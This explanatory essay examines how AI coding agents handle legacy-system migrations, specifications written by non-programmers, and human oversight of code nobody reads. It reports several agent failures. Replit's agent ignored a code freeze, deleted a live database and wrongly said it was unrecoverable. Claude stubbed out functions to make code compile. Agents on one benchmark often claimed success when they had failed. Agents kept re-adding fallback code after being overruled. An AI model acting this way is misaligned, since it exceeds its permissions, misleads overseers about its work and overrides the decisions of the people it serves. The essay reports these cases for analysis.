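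Finally, the business switches to the new system, either all at once or piece by piece. According to Backbase, which sells banking software, Commonwealth Bank proved that each piece worked before moving the next, while TSB suffered outages and a rise in fraud. An agent might recommend a date for the switch and prepare a way to reverse it, but the bank's managers would still have to accept the risk of locking customers out of their accounts. Benchmarks don't test this step because no real customers depend on the result.

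### A rounding rule worth £3.65 million

Suppose a bank pays 4% a year on a savings account that holds £1,168. One day's interest is £0.128. COBOL drops digits that don't fit unless the programmer tells it to round, so the old routine pays £0.12. An agent rewrites the routine in Java with ordinary rounding, and the new version pays £0.13. Over a million such accounts, the difference is

£0.01 × 1,000,000 × 365 = £3.65 million a year.

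If the balances varied, the two methods would give different results only about half the time, and the difference would be closer to £1.8 million. Neither method is exactly right. Ignoring compound interest, each of the original accounts should earn £46.72 a year, but the old routine pays £43.80 and the new one pays £47.45.

A test that recorded £0.12 for this balance would fail on the new version, and an agent could correct the rounding within minutes. But a test with a balance of £1,122 would pass, because the daily interest of about £0.123 becomes £0.12 under both methods. Ferenczi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't check for differences in how COBOL and Java round certain numbers.

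Even a perfect set of tests can only show what the old routine pays. If the account's terms require the bank to ignore fractions of a penny, the new system must also cut £0.128 to £0.12. If the terms set a rate of 4% and don't mention fractions, the routine may have a bug that has underpaid customers for decades. An agent that can read the terms may be able to tell which case applies. But if the terms are unclear, the bank has to decide whether to keep paying £0.12 and whether it owes anyone money. It also has to consider its other systems. If a ledger program calculates interest the same way as the routine, the ledger will stop balancing if the bank changes only one of them.

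Ferenczi and colleagues recommend first copying the old behaviour, including its bugs, and improving the code only once people trust the new system. This keeps the translation separate from decisions about policy. It works well as long as the agent reports the oddities it copies, so that someone at the bank knows to decide whether to keep them.

### A rewrite with a full test suite

The 11-day rewrite that Cherny described in his talk was almost certainly that of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains how agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory-management mistakes, which Rust can prevent or detect before the program runs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an early version of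 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time to translate all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but at that point none of the code worked. Claude then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and spent most of the remaining time getting the tests to pass.

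Sumner describes much more human work than the single prompt in Huxiu's summary of Cherny's talk. He ran about 50 workflows and monitored them for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents overwrote each other's changes. Later, when instructed to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions with empty placeholders. Sumner corrected such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than fixing the code by hand.

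The rewrite depended on Bun's tests. On Linux, 60,624 tests make almost 1.4 million individual checks. The developer Willison (2026) points out that it was crucial that the tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, because this meant the same tests could check both versions. The new code passed all of them before Sumner merged it. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it.

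Even so, users and developers have since found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig did necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust removes that kind of check from the released program, along with the work inside it, so the program failed only after release. The team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has used the new version since June.

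Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Willison quotes, concludes that projects used to be locked into their programming language and increasingly aren't. That seems right for programs with tests as good as Bun's. Bun also still had its creator, who knew the code well enough to notice when the agents were going wrong. Few forty-year-old banking systems have tests that good or a creator who is still around.

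### When agents don't have the tests

Agents do much worse when they have to find out for themselves what the new program must preserve. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, gave agents 20 migrations of real open-source projects, such as rewriting a C library in Rust. The agents had the original program and could run it, but they couldn't see the tests. Each had between 6 and 30 hours. The researchers checked the results in three stages:

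1. A model read both versions to check that the agent had really replaced the old technology. Without this stage, an agent could pass every test by handing back the original.
2. The new program had to pass every one of a fixed set of tests, on average more than 6,000 per project.
3. Six other agents each had an hour to find an input on which the old and new programs behaved differently.

Only 28 of 520 attempts passed all three stages. In 252 cases, the agent completed the migration but broke something. Of the 340 attempts that passed the first stage, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% passed them all, and 18 attempts failed exactly one test. In one project, four models made the same mistake of changing the format of the site's web addresses, which would have broken every bookmark. Agents did worst at rewriting programs in another language, succeeding in 4 of 182 attempts.

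This standard is very strict. Bun might have failed it too, since it had 19 regressions. The first stage also rejected some Rust programs for following the original C too closely. But a bank would have good reason to be equally strict with its interest calculations.

The third stage gives some grounds for optimism, because it suggests that agents can find many of the mistakes other agents make. The checking agents found differences in 60 of the 88 programs that had passed every fixed test, usually in less than 20 minutes. One of them noticed that the original program accepted times written with a comma instead of a decimal point, because of a quirk in the code it relied on, while the new version treated them as plain text. The experiment didn't send these findings back to the first agent for repair. Sumner's workflows did include a similar repair step, which may partly explain why they succeeded.

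A second benchmark shows rapid progress, but perhaps not on COBOL. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), models must rewrite each of 30 programs written in modern languages in four other modern languages, and 10 COBOL programs in Java. By the end of October the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8% of the hidden tests, compared with 39.9% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Vals AI, only Claude Fable 5 completely reproduced any of the modern programs, in 6 of 120 migrations.

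COBOL makes up a quarter of Vals AI's overall score, so the COBOL score is four times the overall score minus three times the score for modern languages. That gives about 70% for Sonnet 5.5 and about 69% for Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 4.6 scored only 30% on the modern languages. Several models from other companies also scored almost exactly 70% on COBOL. Either the remaining COBOL tests need something that all these models lack, or some of the tests are faulty. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with a version that has revised tests.

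Other evidence on COBOL is thin or comes from companies with something to sell. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes its benchmark for translating COBOL as the first known. Its 143 pairs of COBOL and Java programs were adapted from solutions to short programming exercises, which have little in common with a bank's systems. On *Legacy-Bench*, a test by Factory, which makes coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 18.1% on COBOL. In 97% of all failures on that benchmark, the agent had concluded that it succeeded. In OpenAI's own tests in October 2026, its newest models mostly passed. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) adds that a migration should be judged by whether it preserves business logic, exact arithmetic and behaviour in daily use.

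### Missing rules in a working business system

The most detailed evidence about ordinary business software comes from a system for managing shopping malls. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 migrate 12 of the system's features from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, to the modern language C#. Alves, who maintains the system, listed by hand 331 things the old code did, such as checking a value or updating a record. The agent then migrated each feature in a single attempt without help.

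| Complexity of feature | Behaviour preserved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 47% | $10.23 |

The agent preserved 70% of the listed behaviour overall. Of the 100 failures, 94 were things it had left out and 6 were things it had implemented badly. For example, when a purchase needed approval, the old system emailed the people who could approve it and kept the request pending until they did. The new version saved the request but never contacted them. Such a program would look fine in a demonstration, and the company might not discover the problem until somebody had bought something without permission.

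The agent could read all the relevant code, so most of these omissions show limited ability. It did well when the original programmers had kept a feature's rules in one place, but badly when they had scattered them among the forms that users fill in. It also missed rules that didn't look like rules, such as a filter that kept invalid records off a list by hiding any brand whose number was zero or less.

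These results probably understate what agents can do now. The 12 migrations took about an hour and cost $50.29 in total, so the researchers could have afforded many more attempts, or a second agent to compare the two versions. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since. But a company that looked only at the results for simple features would have greatly overestimated how well the agents handled complex ones.

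### What companies and governments report

Organisations that have used AI for migrations mostly report how much time they saved. AWS's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world* says that the financial technology company Fiserv finished a project in 17 months that would otherwise have taken at least 29. AWS sells the tool that Fiserv used, and nobody can check how long the project would have taken without it. The Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco and its supplier GFT say that agents sped up moving the bank's overnight jobs off its mainframe, a large central computer, by up to 70%. IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026) notes that the two companies don't disclose how long the work took before or how many jobs they have moved.

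Government cases tend to concern the early steps of replacing an old system. BCG's *How GenAI Is Rewriting the Rules of Legacy Tech Modernization* describes an agency that couldn't safely change its core system, because an outside company had built it and the agency lacked the documentation to understand it. BCG's agents analysed and summarised the code, which is useful but comes well before a replacement. The networking company Cisco has a more ambitious plan to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS. The plan dates from November 2026 and isn't yet evidence that agents can do it.

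These reports suggest that AI makes migrations faster, probably by a useful amount. But none of them gives the number of errors that customers or staff found after the switch, which would be the best measure of success.

Thomas argues that translating the code leaves most of the problem unsolved. A bank's COBOL runs on a mainframe whose hardware, database and security software have developed together for decades, and a bank that replaces the system must also reproduce their speed and reliability. IBM makes those mainframes and benefits if customers keep them. The argument is still reasonable, because a program that calculates interest correctly is no use if it can't finish before the branches open. But Thomas also says that about 40% of COBOL runs on other kinds of computer, where the objection is much weaker.

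### Would better documentation and wider access help?

The omissions in the shopping-mall system resemble the errors of ignorance that Goedecke sees when agents work on large company codebases. Another such error is writing code that doesn't match the company's style. Documentation should largely fix mismatched style, because a company can write down its conventions once and check code against them automatically. It should also help agents find the right system to change.

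It is less likely to recover forgotten rules. The agent in the shopping-mall study had written notes on how the old code was organised, and still missed rules that were available to it. Alves and colleagues advise developers to state important restrictions explicitly rather than rely on an agent to infer them. That is good advice for rules that somebody knows about, but much of the work on a legacy system is finding the others. Old documents can also be wrong. If the shop's manual says that the accounting package pays every supplier within 30 days, and the code holds back payments above £5,000, an agent can point out the conflict but may have no way to tell which one the shop should follow.

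Goedecke's other category, paranoia, also includes writing fallbacks for programs that should stop when something goes wrong. Suppose the shop's new accounting package can't read one of the invoices in the nightly file. If it skips the invoice, the accounts will be wrong and nobody will know, whereas if it stops, the bookkeeper can correct the invoice in the morning. A written instruction to stop and alert the bookkeeper would prevent this error. But Goedecke says agents sometimes refuse to accept a risk and keep putting the extra code back, or argue persuasively that it matters.

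Overruling a cautious agent is harder to justify in a legacy system. The filter that hid brands numbered zero or less was useful, though it might have looked like a needless precaution. An engineer who has worked on a system for years may know which checks are safe to remove. If that engineer has retired, the people who remain may be no better able than the agent to judge which checks are needed.

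Giving an agent wider access would help with some of this. An agent that could see which programs open the nightly file would discover that the warehouse depends on it. One that could study several years of real transactions could work out which unusual cases occur and test those first. But a bank's transactions contain its customers' private information, and American Express used no customer data in its experiment. Each bank decides, within the limits of privacy law, how much of that data an agent may see. A bank that refuses access will have to rely more on staff who are allowed to see the data.

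## Can people without technical training specify software well enough?

The kitchenware shop's owner remembers the phone call with the restaurant chain, knows which customers deserve leniency and has the authority to set a refund policy. A programmer who joins the project has to learn what the owner knows through interviews, and misses some of it. If an agent can write the code and ask about whatever the owner forgets to mention, the owner may specify the refund button better than the programmer would. Likewise, a lawyer may be the best person to specify software for lawyers. This argument assumes that a model can acquire a programmer's skill more easily than a programmer can acquire the owner's knowledge.

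Narayanan and Kapoor consider the example of legal software and bet against the prediction, which they think confuses vibe coding with agentic engineering, and writing code with the whole of software development. They add that people had the same hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and that "it never happened". They think the barrier was a shortage of the skilled judgement needed to make good decisions and remain accountable for them, not the syntax. They concede that the dispute may be partly about words, since people will spend more time getting computers to do new things whatever their job titles. The history is a fair test of their bet, but it is more mixed than they suggest.

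### Earlier attempts to do without programmers

In May 1959, 41 people from computer manufacturers, government and industry met at the Pentagon to plan a common programming language for business. They agreed unanimously that more people should be able to program, and most wanted the language to use as much English as possible, even if that made it less powerful. The result was COBOL, which its designers expected novices to write and managers to read. Instructions such as "MOVE x TO y" look readable, but the English words didn't make their meaning precise. Charles Katz of General Electric warned that nobody could interpret the first version unambiguously, and the designers didn't finish tidying up its grammar until 1963. COBOL became a language for professional programmers, and banks now have trouble replacing those who have retired.

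The designers of SQL, a language for asking questions of a database, had more specific users in mind. Chamberlin and Boyce, in *SEQUEL*, the 1974 paper that introduced it, name accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners who would be willing to learn a simple language. One of their examples shows why simple English words weren't enough. A department store has these records:

| Name | Department | Manager |
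|---|---|---|
| John | Shoe | Bob |
| Fred | Shoe | Frank |
| Fred | Toy | Bob |
| Bill | Toy | Frank |

An accountant might want a list of employees who work in the shoe department and have Bob as a manager. John works in the shoe department under Bob. Fred works in both the shoe and toy departments, but Bob manages him only in the toy department. A query that looks for both facts in the same row returns only John. A query that lists the shoe staff, lists Bob's staff and keeps the names on both lists returns John and Fred. Both queries are valid, so an accountant who picked the wrong one would get the wrong list and no error message.

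By the end of the 1970s, companies wanted far more software than their programmers could write. *End Users as Application Developers* (1979) proposed eliminating "the programmer middle man" by letting users build it themselves. James Martin argued in the preface to his 1982 book *Application Development Without Programmers*, quoted by Willison (2025) in a piece of the same title, that computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that most computers would have to do at least some of their work without programmers. *The Last One*, an article about a program generator from the same period, promised "bug free code" within minutes and no more need for expensive experts. *Want to be a programmer?*, a 1983 New Zealand newspaper article, reported that a Dr Boswell had counted 38 programming aids that would "help get rid of programmers" and expected the remaining programmers to need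 more skill. The same article reported that the number of people in computer operating had tripled since 1971.

EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) found large and small companies where staff outside the computing department wrote their own queries, reports and some complete applications, with "impressive benefits". One such system, RAMIS, took a few days to learn, and a large company might have several hundred users. Meanwhile, the professionals moved on to other work. Willison (2026) quotes D. Richard Hipp, who created the database program SQLite, as saying that the job of people who wrote database queries in COBOL "changed a little bit" when SQL replaced code that had taken them real effort with a short specification.

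Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these tools didn't replace programmers. If they also mean that nobody else built anything, they are wrong, because people without technical training took over the tasks where they could state the question in a line or two and recognise a sensible answer.

### What happened with spreadsheets

VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979, let an accountant type a formula into a grid and see the result immediately. A formula is a small program, though few people who write one would call it that. In 2005, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers estimated that by 2012 more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Not all of them write formulas, but the gap is large enough that non-programmers must have built many working tools.

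They also built a great many faulty ones. Raymond Panko, who spent decades studying spreadsheet errors, collected the results of audits and found mistakes in close to nine out of ten of the spreadsheets that people had checked. Typically between 1% and 5% of the formulas were wrong. If each formula is wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a spreadsheet with *n* formulas contains at least one error is

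1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 1% of formulas contain an error, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Panko points out that programmers make mistakes at similar rates, but they expect to, and spend much of their time on testing and review. People who build spreadsheets rarely test or review their work and tend to be confident in the result.

Knowing a subject well does little to protect people from mistakes in the software they write for it. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt and growth. Three years later a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, found that one of their spreadsheet formulas averaged 15 countries when it should have averaged 20. This wasn't the largest problem with their calculation, but two leading experts had known exactly what they wanted to calculate and hadn't noticed that the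 spreadsheet calculated something else.

Businesses kept using spreadsheets that contained mistakes because this was often better than waiting a year for the computing department. Whether people without technical training can specify software well enough depends heavily on what happens when they get it wrong.

### Is a complete specification already a program?

The software developer Jason Gorman, quoted in Willison (2024), repeats a standard joke among programmers that they will be replaced by people who can tell a computer "precisely what they want it to do", which is what programmers already do. In a later piece, quoted in Willison (2025), Gorman argues that the hard part with punched cards, COBOL and language models alike is "knowing exactly what to ask for".

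The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in natural language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s. He denied that formal notation makes programming difficult, because its few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. In his account, Greek mathematics stalled because it remained verbal and pictorial, whereas symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. Instructing machines in English would shift work to the machine, he argued, but it would also add the work of communicating through a less precise interface. He suspected that such machines would be as difficult to use as to make.

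That guess now looks wrong, since hundreds of millions of people give instructions to language models without difficulty. Dijkstra was thinking of a machine that faithfully carries out nonsensical orders, but a language model can flag them. It also writes the code, so the programming language's checks still apply. The argument is still right that people can easily miss ambiguity in the English they write. An agent asked for the shoe staff who work for Bob will write one of the two queries, and the programming language's checks can't detect that it was the wrong one.

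But the agent can ask a question such as "Fred works for Bob, but only in the toy department. Should he be on the list?" Anybody at the store could answer that without knowing any SQL. COBOL, SQL and spreadsheets can't ask such questions, and this is the best reason to expect a different outcome this time. However, the agent has to notice that there is something to ask, and in the tests of vague requests the agents often didn't.

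Hardly anyone needs a complete specification, so the claim that a complete specification is a program is also less damaging than it sounds. If the shop's manager asks for a page that adds up last month's refunds, thousands of different programs would be acceptable. The specification only has to exclude the unacceptable programs that the agent might otherwise write, so an agent that is better at guessing what the manager wants needs a shorter specification.

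The agent's guesses have to be very good, though, because a request can leave many details open. Suppose it leaves 30 open, and the agent chooses acceptably 95% of the time. If the choices are independent, all 30 will be acceptable only about 21% of the time. At 99%, the figure is 74%. A person who tries the result and complains can correct many of the bad guesses, but only those whose effects they can see.

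### What a model can fill in

Two things determine whether it is safe to leave a detail to the model. One is whether there is a usual answer, which the model will probably have learned. The other is whether the person who asked for the software would notice a bad choice. The refund button has details of every kind:

| Detail | Is there a usual answer? | Would the owner notice a bad choice? |
|---|---|---|
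| Where the button goes on the page | Yes | Immediately |
| Whether a customer can open a stranger's order | Yes | Probably not |
| Whether the refund includes postage | No | After the first few refunds |
| How long to keep customers' photographs of damaged pans | No | Only after a complaint or a leak |

The shop owner can let the agent place the button and can move it later. Postage is nearly as easy, because the owner has an opinion about it and will see the amounts. Even without technical training, the owner can specify these things better than a programmer can.

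The stranger's order is different because the owner would certainly want it to be private but might not think to say so, just as nobody tells a builder that a house should have a lock. A capable agent should add the rule without being told. If it doesn't, the owner's tests won't reveal the problem, because the owner will log in, open the right order and see that the button works. Someone with technical training would know to try opening somebody else's order.

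The photographs are the hardest case. Privacy law sets some limits, but beyond those the agent has no answer to look up, and the owner doesn't know that there is a decision to make about how long to keep them. Once somebody raises the question, though, an owner can decide without technical training that six months is long enough. In such cases technical people mostly contribute a list of questions, which a model could learn to ask. It would be harder for the owner to check that the program actually deletes the photographs after six months.

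### How professionals write specifications for agents

Professional developers would have good reason to write only a plain description of what the software should do if that were enough. Many of them now practise *spec-driven development*, in which a developer and an agent write a specification and the agent then works from it. GitHub, Amazon and others sell or give away tools for this. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the toolmakers' advice with what people do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools, analysed 99 relevant Reddit discussions, and examined 266 active public repositories with almost 37,000 specification files.

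Most toolmakers advise people to write down *what* the software should do and leave *how* to a separate design document, which would suit people without technical training. But when researchers used a language model to check a sample of 1,000 specifications, 77.6% contained implementation details by their weighted estimate, and in 58.2% the details filled a section or more. Three-quarters of the specifications with such details named particular functions, data structures, library versions and the like, which most people without technical training couldn't do.

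There are several possible reasons for this. One interviewee's team adds instructions on how to build something where they think the AI is weak, so better models may make those instructions unnecessary. Others add facts that the agent can't guess, such as how the company's internal systems exchange data. The details may also come from the tools' templates or from the agents, which drafted most of the specifications while people supplied the intent and corrected the result. So the 77.6% doesn't mean that the people involved had to know all these details. The sample is also mostly open-source software made with two tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit.

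Most of the professionals who use the tools told Agarwal and colleagues that they read specifications only in part or have other agents review them. Those who read everything usually worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. Partial reading can be sensible, because the statement of the problem matters more than the file paths. But a misunderstanding that nobody catches in the specification can carry over into the agent's code and tests.

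Specifications also stop matching the code. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets user sessions to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent writes 60, it has departed from the specification. If somebody later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can find the mismatch in both cases but can't determine which number is right. A non-technical owner is at no disadvantage in deciding that, provided somebody asks whether sessions should last 30 minutes or 60.

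It isn't clear that the documents themselves improve the software. Most practitioners said that agents worked more reliably with them, but couldn't tell whether this was because models had improved over the same period. One team reported on Reddit that the method used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and after months of use concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Several people did find that the agent's questions and drafts helped them work out what they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing agents that receive a specification, agents whose user wrote one but withheld it, and agents whose user never wrote one. If the second group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from thinking the problem through, which people without technical training can do as well as anyone.

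Most of the study's participants who set or checked *acceptance criteria*, the conditions that finished software must meet, didn't complain that verification was difficult, which is encouraging for people who know the business but not the code. The shop's owner could write some excellent criteria, such as what a customer should get back after returning one pan from a three-for-two offer. A few such cases, with the right amounts filled in, would specify the rule better than a paragraph of prose. But every interviewee had at least a year's experience of software development, so the study doesn't show how well an owner would manage alone.

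### Beginners and experts with the same tools

Much of the evidence about beginners comes from students. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined prompts for short functions, written by students who had taken one programming course. The students who failed might have lacked the technical vocabulary, or they might not have realised how much information the model needed. Swapping technical terms in the prompts for others made little difference, but whether a prompt contained the necessary information predicted success. Students often got stuck because they kept rewording a prompt without adding what was missing.

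This evidence supports both sides. The students didn't need to talk like programmers, which is encouraging for lawyers. But they did need to recognise which facts would determine what the program should do, and that is much of what programmers learn from practice. The tasks were also small puzzles with known answers, and the models were weaker than today's and their replies didn't include questions.

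Experience with AI tools seems to matter too. In the paper on specification-driven development, Alenezi cites an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, in which AI assistance cut the median time to add a feature by 30.7%. Habitual AI users gained more, with an estimated speedup of 55.9%. People can get this experience without a computer science degree, so practice may close some of the gap between novices and experts. However, these figures measure speed, and a novice's main problem is judging whether the result is any good.

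Narayanan and Kapoor describe chief executives as confident novices with a lot of influence. They cite Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and thinks chief executives are especially likely to overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype but don't see the 90% of the work that turns it into a product. The 90% is more a figure of speech than a measurement. But the prototype looks finished, and someone who has never run a service for paying customers has no way to know what it lacks.

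Agarwal and colleagues found that a single app-building service, caffeine.ai, had put 13,749 projects on GitHub by July 2026, one for each app. This count is weak evidence on whether people without technical training can specify software well enough, because it doesn't show who asked for the apps, whether they worked or whether anybody still uses them.

### Two failures, and what the vendors changed

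In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from a description. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin got it back.

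A better specification would not have prevented this. The instruction "don't change anything" was already clear, but nothing enforced it. The agent was working directly on the live app's database and had permission to delete it. A professional developer would normally give the agent a separate copy, so that a mistake or an ignored instruction would do no lasting harm. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that the service would separate the development and live databases automatically. Replit also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which people can plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

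The second, less visible failure involved apps built with Lovable, another such service. These apps often keep their data in an online database that each visitor's browser contacts directly, so only the database's access rules prevent one user from reading another's records. In the spring of 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival company Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 of them let outsiders read data such as names, email addresses and financial details. Lovable had introduced a security scan, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked.

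Narayanan and Kapoor regard reports of agents deleting databases as "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such carelessness is unusual and which remind others to be careful. That is a fair reading of Lemkin's experience, but it fits the Lovable apps much less well. About one in ten of those scanned had the problem, and it made no news until somebody looked for it. The owners could use their apps every day without seeing anything wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work a critical gap.

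Both cases date from 2025, and the vendors' changes matter more for the future than the failures do. After Replit's change, a customer no longer has to know that development and live databases should be separate. Each such fix leaves a non-technical person with one less thing to specify. These fixes work for dangers common to most apps, such as a deleted database, but they can't determine which staff at a particular shop should see which customers' addresses. The exposed apps got that sort of rule wrong.

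### Non-programmers who now build software

People without technical training have also had successes, though many of the reports come from companies that sell the tools. In *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic describes a prototype its lawyers made to direct colleagues to the right member of the legal team. Finance staff with no coding experience wrote the steps of a data task in plain English, and Claude Code carried them out and produced a spreadsheet. Designers directly changed how the company's products looked and behaved, and engineers said they wouldn't normally expect some of these changes from a designer.

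The lawyers' tool is a small version of the legal software that Narayanan and Kapoor bet against. It is also an easy case, because the lawyers knew who handled what and could see at once if the tool sent somebody to the wrong person, and a mistake wasted only a few minutes of a colleague's time. The designers worked on something much more consequential, but engineers had built the codebase and still maintained it, and few shopkeepers have that support.

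Some companies are redefining the jobs. LinkedIn, for example, has replaced its training programme for new product managers with one for "product builders", who learn to code, design and manage products. LinkedIn is betting that one person can cover more of the work with AI's help, but it still trains people to do it. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, six of whom were mainly founders, managers or product managers, and all six also had development experience.

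Specifications can also help people who never work on the code. A product owner told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing", and another interviewee's team came to rely less on its product managers and architects. These benefits appeared in the few organisations where specifications passed between developers and other staff. The benefits were modest in teams made up only of developers.

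### Which software can people specify alone?

People without technical training can mostly specify personal tools well enough. Ewerlöf, who otherwise insists that engineers must understand their code, accepts that nobody needs to read the code of personal software, proofs of concept or throwaway automation whose results people can check. Alenezi considers vibe coding valuable for prototypes, learning and making software creation accessible, and doubts that elaborate specifications are worth the effort for simple projects. The manager who wants last month's refunds on one page knows roughly what the total should be and will bear the consequences if it's wrong, though Panko's audits are a reason to add up one week by hand first.

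The risk from internal tools varies more. Ewerlöf would decide how much effort to spend on understanding code by asking what a mistake costs in that line of business, how many people it would affect, whether it could spread to other systems, and how soon somebody would notice. By those standards, a page that reads a copy of the shop's sales records is nearly as safe as a personal tool, but one that writes to the accounting package is not, even if only three people use it. Someone with technical training could reasonably set up the copies and permissions once, then let the staff build whatever they like within those limits. The owner should also expect useful tools to outgrow their original purpose, as spreadsheets do. The refund page may start as a convenience for one manager and end up producing the figure that the shop reports to its bank.

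Narayanan and Kapoor's bet currently looks safest for products that hold other people's data or move their money. The owner should still decide on postage, leniency and how long to keep a photograph, and an agent that asks good questions can collect those decisions without a programmer. But the customers whose addresses are in the database can't inspect it, and the owner can't tell a working access rule from a broken one by using the website. More capable agents and safer defaults should make broken rules rarer. Until they are rare enough, a shop that wants its own refund button needs either someone who can test it as an attacker would or a payment company that supplies a ready-made one and takes responsibility for its security.

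## Who checks and answers for code that no one has read?

A payment company that supplies the kitchenware shop with a ready-made refund button checks that the button works and takes responsibility if it fails. The first job is *verification*, or establishing whether software meets its specification, and the second is *accountability*, or bearing the consequences when the software does harm. The two are easy to confuse because, when developers write code by hand and read each other's changes, the same people do much of both.

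Agents and other programs can take over any verification they do well, but they can't take over accountability, because an agent has no money to pay compensation and no job or licence to lose. A court could make the company that built the agent pay, but then that company would be accountable. The need for accountability therefore limits agents' authority, and better models don't remove that limit. It is less clear what an accountable person should do when agents write more code than anyone can read.

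### Building a system without reading its code

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a software engineering professor at Purdue University spent 12 weeks directing Anthropic's Claude to build a system that makes lecture slides and other course documents accessible to people with disabilities. The professor set the goals, the architecture and the conditions for accepting work, but inspected almost none of the code. The system had 420,000 lines of production code. Reading all of it once would have taken 35 forty-hour weeks at an assumed 300 lines an hour, and the agents kept changing it.

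When an agent made a mistake, the professor decided whether it was an isolated bug or a sign that the project lacked a rule. If a rule was missing, the professor either added an automatic check that would catch the mistake next time or redesigned the system so that agents could no longer make it. Of the 88 field notes written during the project, 35 mainly concern checks and 20 concern redesigns.

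For example, the project had rules about which parts of the system could use which others. A similar rule at the kitchenware shop might be that only the payments module can contact the payment company. The professor first had agents audit the code for violations. When the code grew too large for one agent to take in, the professor divided it into zones and had agents audit each one separately. These audits were expensive, their results varied, and violations accumulated. The professor then made a catalogue listing each zone's files, its kind of boundary and the checks that applied to it. Ordinary programs could use the catalogue to enforce the rules, and they gradually replaced the auditing agents.

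Agents also often broke rules that nobody had told them about, then spent time repairing the damage after a check failed. To help prevent this, the professor built a tool that uses the catalogue to find which rules apply to the files an agent is about to edit and adds them to the agent's instructions. By the end, the tests, checks, documentation and other supporting material came to 1.16 million lines, almost three times as many as the product.

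This is good evidence that an expert can build a large working system without reading most of its code, but much weaker evidence that the code is sound. The professor accepted work that showed no sign of failure, so a fault that nobody noticed would have stayed in. Some users reported documents that had passed the standard accessibility checkers but lost part of their meaning. The checkers had worked as designed but ignored much of what the accessibility standard requires. This came to light only because people complained, and the professor then replaced the checkers with checks based on the standard itself.

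The study also has only one subject, the professor, who co-wrote it and led the analysis of the notes. The professor had sixteen years of experience and full authority to change anything in the project, and was building a new system with no forgotten rules to preserve. The professor later used the same controls on two smaller projects, which started faster as a result, but new kinds of failure appeared there too.

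Davis and colleagues conclude that better agents make human judgement more consequential. That may be true for now. Judgement was the expensive part of the project, with the professor's salary making up about $50,000 of the $60,000 cost. But they also mention that Claude, which at first never proposed new controls, began to suggest plausible ones once the codebase contained enough examples. Better models may therefore become able to decide which failures call for a new rule.

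### How developers oversee agents

Most developers still review what agents produce, but they take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits on their agents in advance, planned work with them and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agents work, partly because they mostly gave them small tasks that finished quickly.

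The developers talked most about reviewing. Several found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and one felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. To save time, some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others skimmed the code, or treated passing tests as proof that it was correct.

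One developer insisted on reading and approving every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly what the code does. Another reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and thought the lines "looked legit". Both could truthfully say that a person had reviewed the code, but the second review can't have been as useful.

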